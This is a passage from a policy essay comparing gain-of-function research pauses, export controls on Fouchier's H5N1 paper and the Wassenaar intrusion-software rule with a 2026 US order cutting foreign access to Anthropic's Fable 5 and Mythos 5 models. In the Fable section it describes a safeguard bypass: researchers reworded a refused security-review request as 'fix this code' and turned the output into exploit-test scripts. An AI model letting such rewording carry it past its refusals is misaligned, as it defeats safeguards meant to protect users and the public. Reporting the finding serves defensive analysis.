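Biologists who opposed the pauses feared that they would leave the world less prepared for a pandemic. Kanta Subbarao, a virologist at NIH, gave the best example. In 2014 scientists had no mice or other rodents in which to test MERS treatments. Her group had solved this problem for SARS by adapting the virus so that it made mice sicker, but the pause stopped them from doing the same for MERS during an outbreak. *Vagueness and Costs of the Pause on Gain-of-Function (GOF) Experiments on Pathogens* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2014) called pauses "blunt instruments" that could have unintended consequences.

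Critics of the research replied that it had produced little of practical use. Wain-Hobson (2013), in *Pandemic influenza viruses*, argued that making H5N1 more transmissible would not help scientists predict a pandemic or develop better vaccines. *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* examines a list of benefits that defenders of gain-of-function research had compiled. None of the listed experiments that created or enhanced a potential pandemic pathogen had led to an approved product.

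That is a good argument against grand claims for the ferret experiments, but it doesn't apply to what Subbarao wanted. Researchers may need a sick mouse to find out whether a drug works, even though the mouse is not itself something a regulator approves. The pause did the most harm by stopping useful work close to the experiments that worried people. Clearer limits and quick exemptions would avoid much of this harm. The government did exempt ten of the 21 projects it had paused, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, and Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that all ten involved flu or MERS.

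The same complaint is more serious for the permanent ban, because researchers can't wait for it to end. ASM warned that the ban would make it harder for the country to respond to future outbreaks. Supporters of the ban have to show that the banned experiments are not worth doing under any conditions, while supporters of a pause only have to show that the rules aren't ready.

For AI companies, the main drawback of pausing is that rivals may keep going. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about a fifth of a four-month lead over open-weight models. The loss was probably smaller, because the first pause covered only some training and researchers could do other work. But closed rivals may be only weeks behind, and pausing every two months would noticeably reduce a company's lead over them. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that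 open-weight models with such strong hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". A company that believes this has a reason to keep its pauses short.

An AI company that pauses training after an accident may restart too early, and outsiders can't easily tell. At the CDC's anthrax laboratory, inspectors from the Department of Agriculture investigated for two weeks, and the laboratory could not resume work with dangerous agents until it had made the corrections they required. An AI company could similarly let outside testers try to break its new containment before it restarts a large training run. Two weeks of testing would reduce the company's lead, but by less than a second accident and another pause would.

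## Export controls on papers and models

Export controls apply to anyone who sends a controlled item abroad, so unlike a funding pause, they can stop a company that pays for its own research. Governments designed these rules for such things as missile parts, but their lists also cover "technology", meaning the information someone needs to develop, make or use a listed item. Emailing a blueprint to another country can therefore be an export. In the United States, explaining the blueprint to a colleague in the same room can be one too, if the colleague is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The law treats the conversation as an export to the colleague's home country, known as a deemed export.

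### A licence to submit a paper

The European Union's export control list in 2012 included highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and the technology for producing them. While NSABB and the journals were arguing about Ron Fouchier's H5N1 paper, the Dutch government told him he needed an export licence to send the revised version to Science in Washington. He had sent the first version to the journal in 2011 without a licence, so American editors and NSABB's members had already read the details.

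Fouchier at first said he would submit the paper without permission, but then applied for an export licence under protest. The government granted it on 27 April 2012, and Science published the paper in June. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, continued to contest the requirement because it wanted a ruling that he had never needed a licence.

The EU rules exempt information already in the public domain and basic scientific research, meaning work done mainly to gain new knowledge and not for a specific practical purpose. Erasmus relied on both exemptions, but a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments in September 2013. The judges thought the exemptions should be narrow because the rules exist to stop the spread of weapons. Fouchier's methods were public, but he had used them to reach a result that was not public. The judges also considered making a virus that spreads through the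 air to be a practical aim.

The court's reading of "public domain" is awkward for any scientist, because a new result can't be public until somebody publishes it. Its reading of "practical" could cover much of virology, where most experiments have some connection to a vaccine or a drug. The European Society for Virology complained to the president of the European Commission.

In July 2015, after three years of litigation, an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment without deciding whether Dutch virologists needed permission to submit a paper. It held that Erasmus had nothing to gain from its objection, because the government had granted the licence. To get an answer, a virologist would probably have to be refused a licence, or publish without one and risk prosecution.

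### How redaction can create a need for a licence

US export rules exempt "fundamental research", whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as long as the scientists have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The exemption follows the same principle of openness as the 1985 presidential directive.

The exemption can leave a laboratory facing more export restrictions if it withholds dangerous details than if it publishes them. Suppose an American team finds dangerous mutations in one of the 15 agents on the 2012 list. If it publishes them, anyone in the world can read them without a licence. If it withholds them from the paper and shares them only with vetted flu laboratories, they may no longer count as fundamental research. The team could then need one licence to send them to a health agency in Vietnam and another to show them to a Chinese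 colleague in the same building. This was one of the obstacles that led NSABB to conclude in 2012 that redaction wasn't feasible.

Harris told the National Academies committee that a funder could cause the same problem by reserving the right to review manuscripts before publication. She still saw some merit in licensing, because officials can approve an application and the system offers "an orderly, legally-based process" for deciding who gets the withheld part. Her point is fair, because nobody at the 2012 Geneva meeting could say who would make those decisions. But licensing would work much better for five recipients than for a hundred health agencies during an outbreak.

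### The rule on "intrusion software"

The roughly 40 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common export control lists, and each country writes them into its own law. In December 2013 they added tools for "intrusion software" to the lists, mainly because European companies were selling spyware to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring or defeats a device's protections, and then takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside.

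The group controlled the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The control on technology worried security researchers. In the invented image library, the picture that runs a hidden command would fit the definition of intrusion software. The researcher could send that picture abroad, but might need a licence to explain to a maintainer in another country how it worked. Maintainers need that explanation to write a good fix.

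When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. The rule could have covered emails, bug reports and conversations between Google's own engineers in different countries. Japan had already adopted the controls, and that September HP withdrew from running a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications. Such contests pay researchers to reveal flaws, which the organisers then report to the makers.

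Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, was one of the US experts who renegotiated the text. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she recalls that the original wording would have required licences for the urgent exchanges needed to respond to attacks. If a licence took weeks to obtain, it would arrive too late to help a company whose network had just been breached.

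In December 2017, the Wassenaar countries agreed to exempt "vulnerability disclosure" from the controls on technology. The term covers finding a flaw and reporting it to, or analysing it with, the people responsible for fixing it. A similar exemption covers exchanges with people dealing with an attack. Neither exemption depends on nationality. They cover the researcher with the image library, but they still don't cover two researchers who swap exploit techniques without involving a maintainer.

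The controls had some effect on their intended target. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of the spyware company Hacking Team, which then had to seek approval for individual sales outside the EU. But researchers waited four years for the exemption, and the US version took effect only in 2022.

### Friday evening, 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 pm in Washington, it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

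Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Checking passports at login would not have been enough. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that a customer may have built a model into an internal tool that foreign employees use without logging in to Anthropic. The firm knew of no earlier case of the US applying export controls to a particular frontier model.

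Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026) identifies two legal grounds, a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and a regulation against exports for military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the regulation concerns particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country.

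### The reasons given

The letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said this allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

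Moussouris read the Amazon paper and found it far less alarming. As she explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gave the models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the fixes. A maintainer would want this kind of help from an AI model, although a test script may also show how to exploit the flaw.

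Anthropic tested older and cheaper models on the same material. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. In one case Fable had written code that exploited a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, and Moussouris saw the paper because the company asked for her opinion. But Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken to technical staff involved, also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, had told a House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, and that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The published technical evidence favours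 Anthropic, but the government may have had information about foreign spies that it could not publish.

Even if Sacks was right, a nationality rule was a strange response. A trick that works for foreign users also works for Americans, so the order would still have let American criminals use it. A foreign intelligence service could also have evaded the order by using an American's stolen account.

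### Whether using a model is an export

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that the government might have been controlling:

- **The weights**, the numbers that make up the model. They fit the law best, because somebody who copies them has the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including people who might be needed to repair the safeguards.
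- **Dangerous answers.** Instructions for building a controlled hacking tool could count as technology. This would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the safeguards didn't work.
- **Access to the running model.** The law had not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend it to some remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't reach that far.

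The government's best argument for controlling access is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on many of another model's answers. The essay in Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but US rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner inside the country as a deemed export. The essay argues that it would be inconsistent to treat a model's answers more strictly because someone might learn from them. A company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

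Anthropic might also have argued that the rules exempt software that is already widely available. If that exemption covers model weights, a company that let anyone download its model would have a better claim to it than one that kept the weights on its own servers and watched for misuse. That result would be as odd as export law's treatment of redacted papers.

### Defenders without the model

More than 125 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, which they said had "taken the best models away from defenders". The signatories included Stamos, Moussouris and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered foreign staff at American companies and cyber defenders from international partners.

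Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 too, although the order was not aimed at Americans. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that these included the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to test them and had received access through Project Glasswing. The agency may still have had earlier versions, and Anthropic's other models stayed available to everyone, so defenders lost only what the new models added.

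That loss still mattered because defenders' head start is short. If open-weight models are about four months behind, 18 days is roughly a seventh of the time defenders have with a new model before attackers can download a similar one. The order did not slow the Chinese companies that build open-weight models, unless they had been learning from Fable's answers.

Ferren reports in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned other G7 leaders about depending on American models. A Canadian power company has good reason to hesitate before building its defences around a tool that another government can switch off at short notice.

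### How access returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). The permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The government had therefore already replaced nationality with employer as the test for an individual's access.

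It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Glasswing's foreign partners waited longer for Mythos because Anthropic was still working out wider access with the government. According to DW, the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back.

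Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Moussouris complained that this slows defenders down, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. The complaint is reasonable, since Anthropic's own tests had shown that blocking the technique kept very little from an attacker.

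The procedure is a bigger worry than the filter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that an "is informed" letter doesn't need their approval. A presidential order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which companies can show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed out, which makes the scheme hard to call voluntary.

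### Passports and patches

The three controls differed greatly in speed and reach:

| | Dutch licence | Wassenaar rule | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controlled | One revised manuscript | Tools and knowledge for making or using intrusion software | Foreigners' use of two AI models |
| How fast it acted | Before the paper could be resubmitted | Over several years, country by country | The same evening |
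| Whom it stopped | Fouchier, until he got the licence | Some spyware sales and a hacking contest | Every customer, for at least two weeks |
| How the dispute ended | An appeal court left the main question open | An exemption for defenders after four years | The government withdrew it after 18 days |

The June order was the only one fast enough to matter for a newly released model. It was also the least precise, largely because it depended on nationality.

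Nationality is a poor test for deciding who may work on software flaws. Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, works in France, and Douglas Bagnall, who helps maintain Samba, works in New Zealand. American hospitals and banks run both programs. A nationality rule that keeps a tool from these maintainers leaves Americans less safe, and it still allows American extortionists to use the tool.

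The best argument for considering nationality is that some governments can force people to hand over what they know. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days of learning about them. A foreign researcher who privately warns a Chinese manufacturer may therefore be warning Chinese intelligence too, before a patch exists. But this risk depends on where a company operates, so a Chinese engineer at a firm in Ohio is not under the same duty.

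Microsoft's early-warning programme gives security companies details of flaws shortly before the patches come out. In 2025, after attacks on its SharePoint software raised suspicions of a leak, Microsoft stopped giving exploit code to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. Those companies now get a general written description instead, at the same time as the patch.

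An export rule for AI hacking tools could likewise require a licence for organisations that must share their findings with a hostile government, and for anyone who wants a copy of a restricted model's weights. It should also borrow the 2017 exemption, so that nobody needs a licence to tell a maintainer about a flaw, wherever the maintainer lives. Officials could still act within hours if they learned that a foreign intelligence service was using a model, but they would name the accounts or organisations involved so that the company could block them without cutting off other users.
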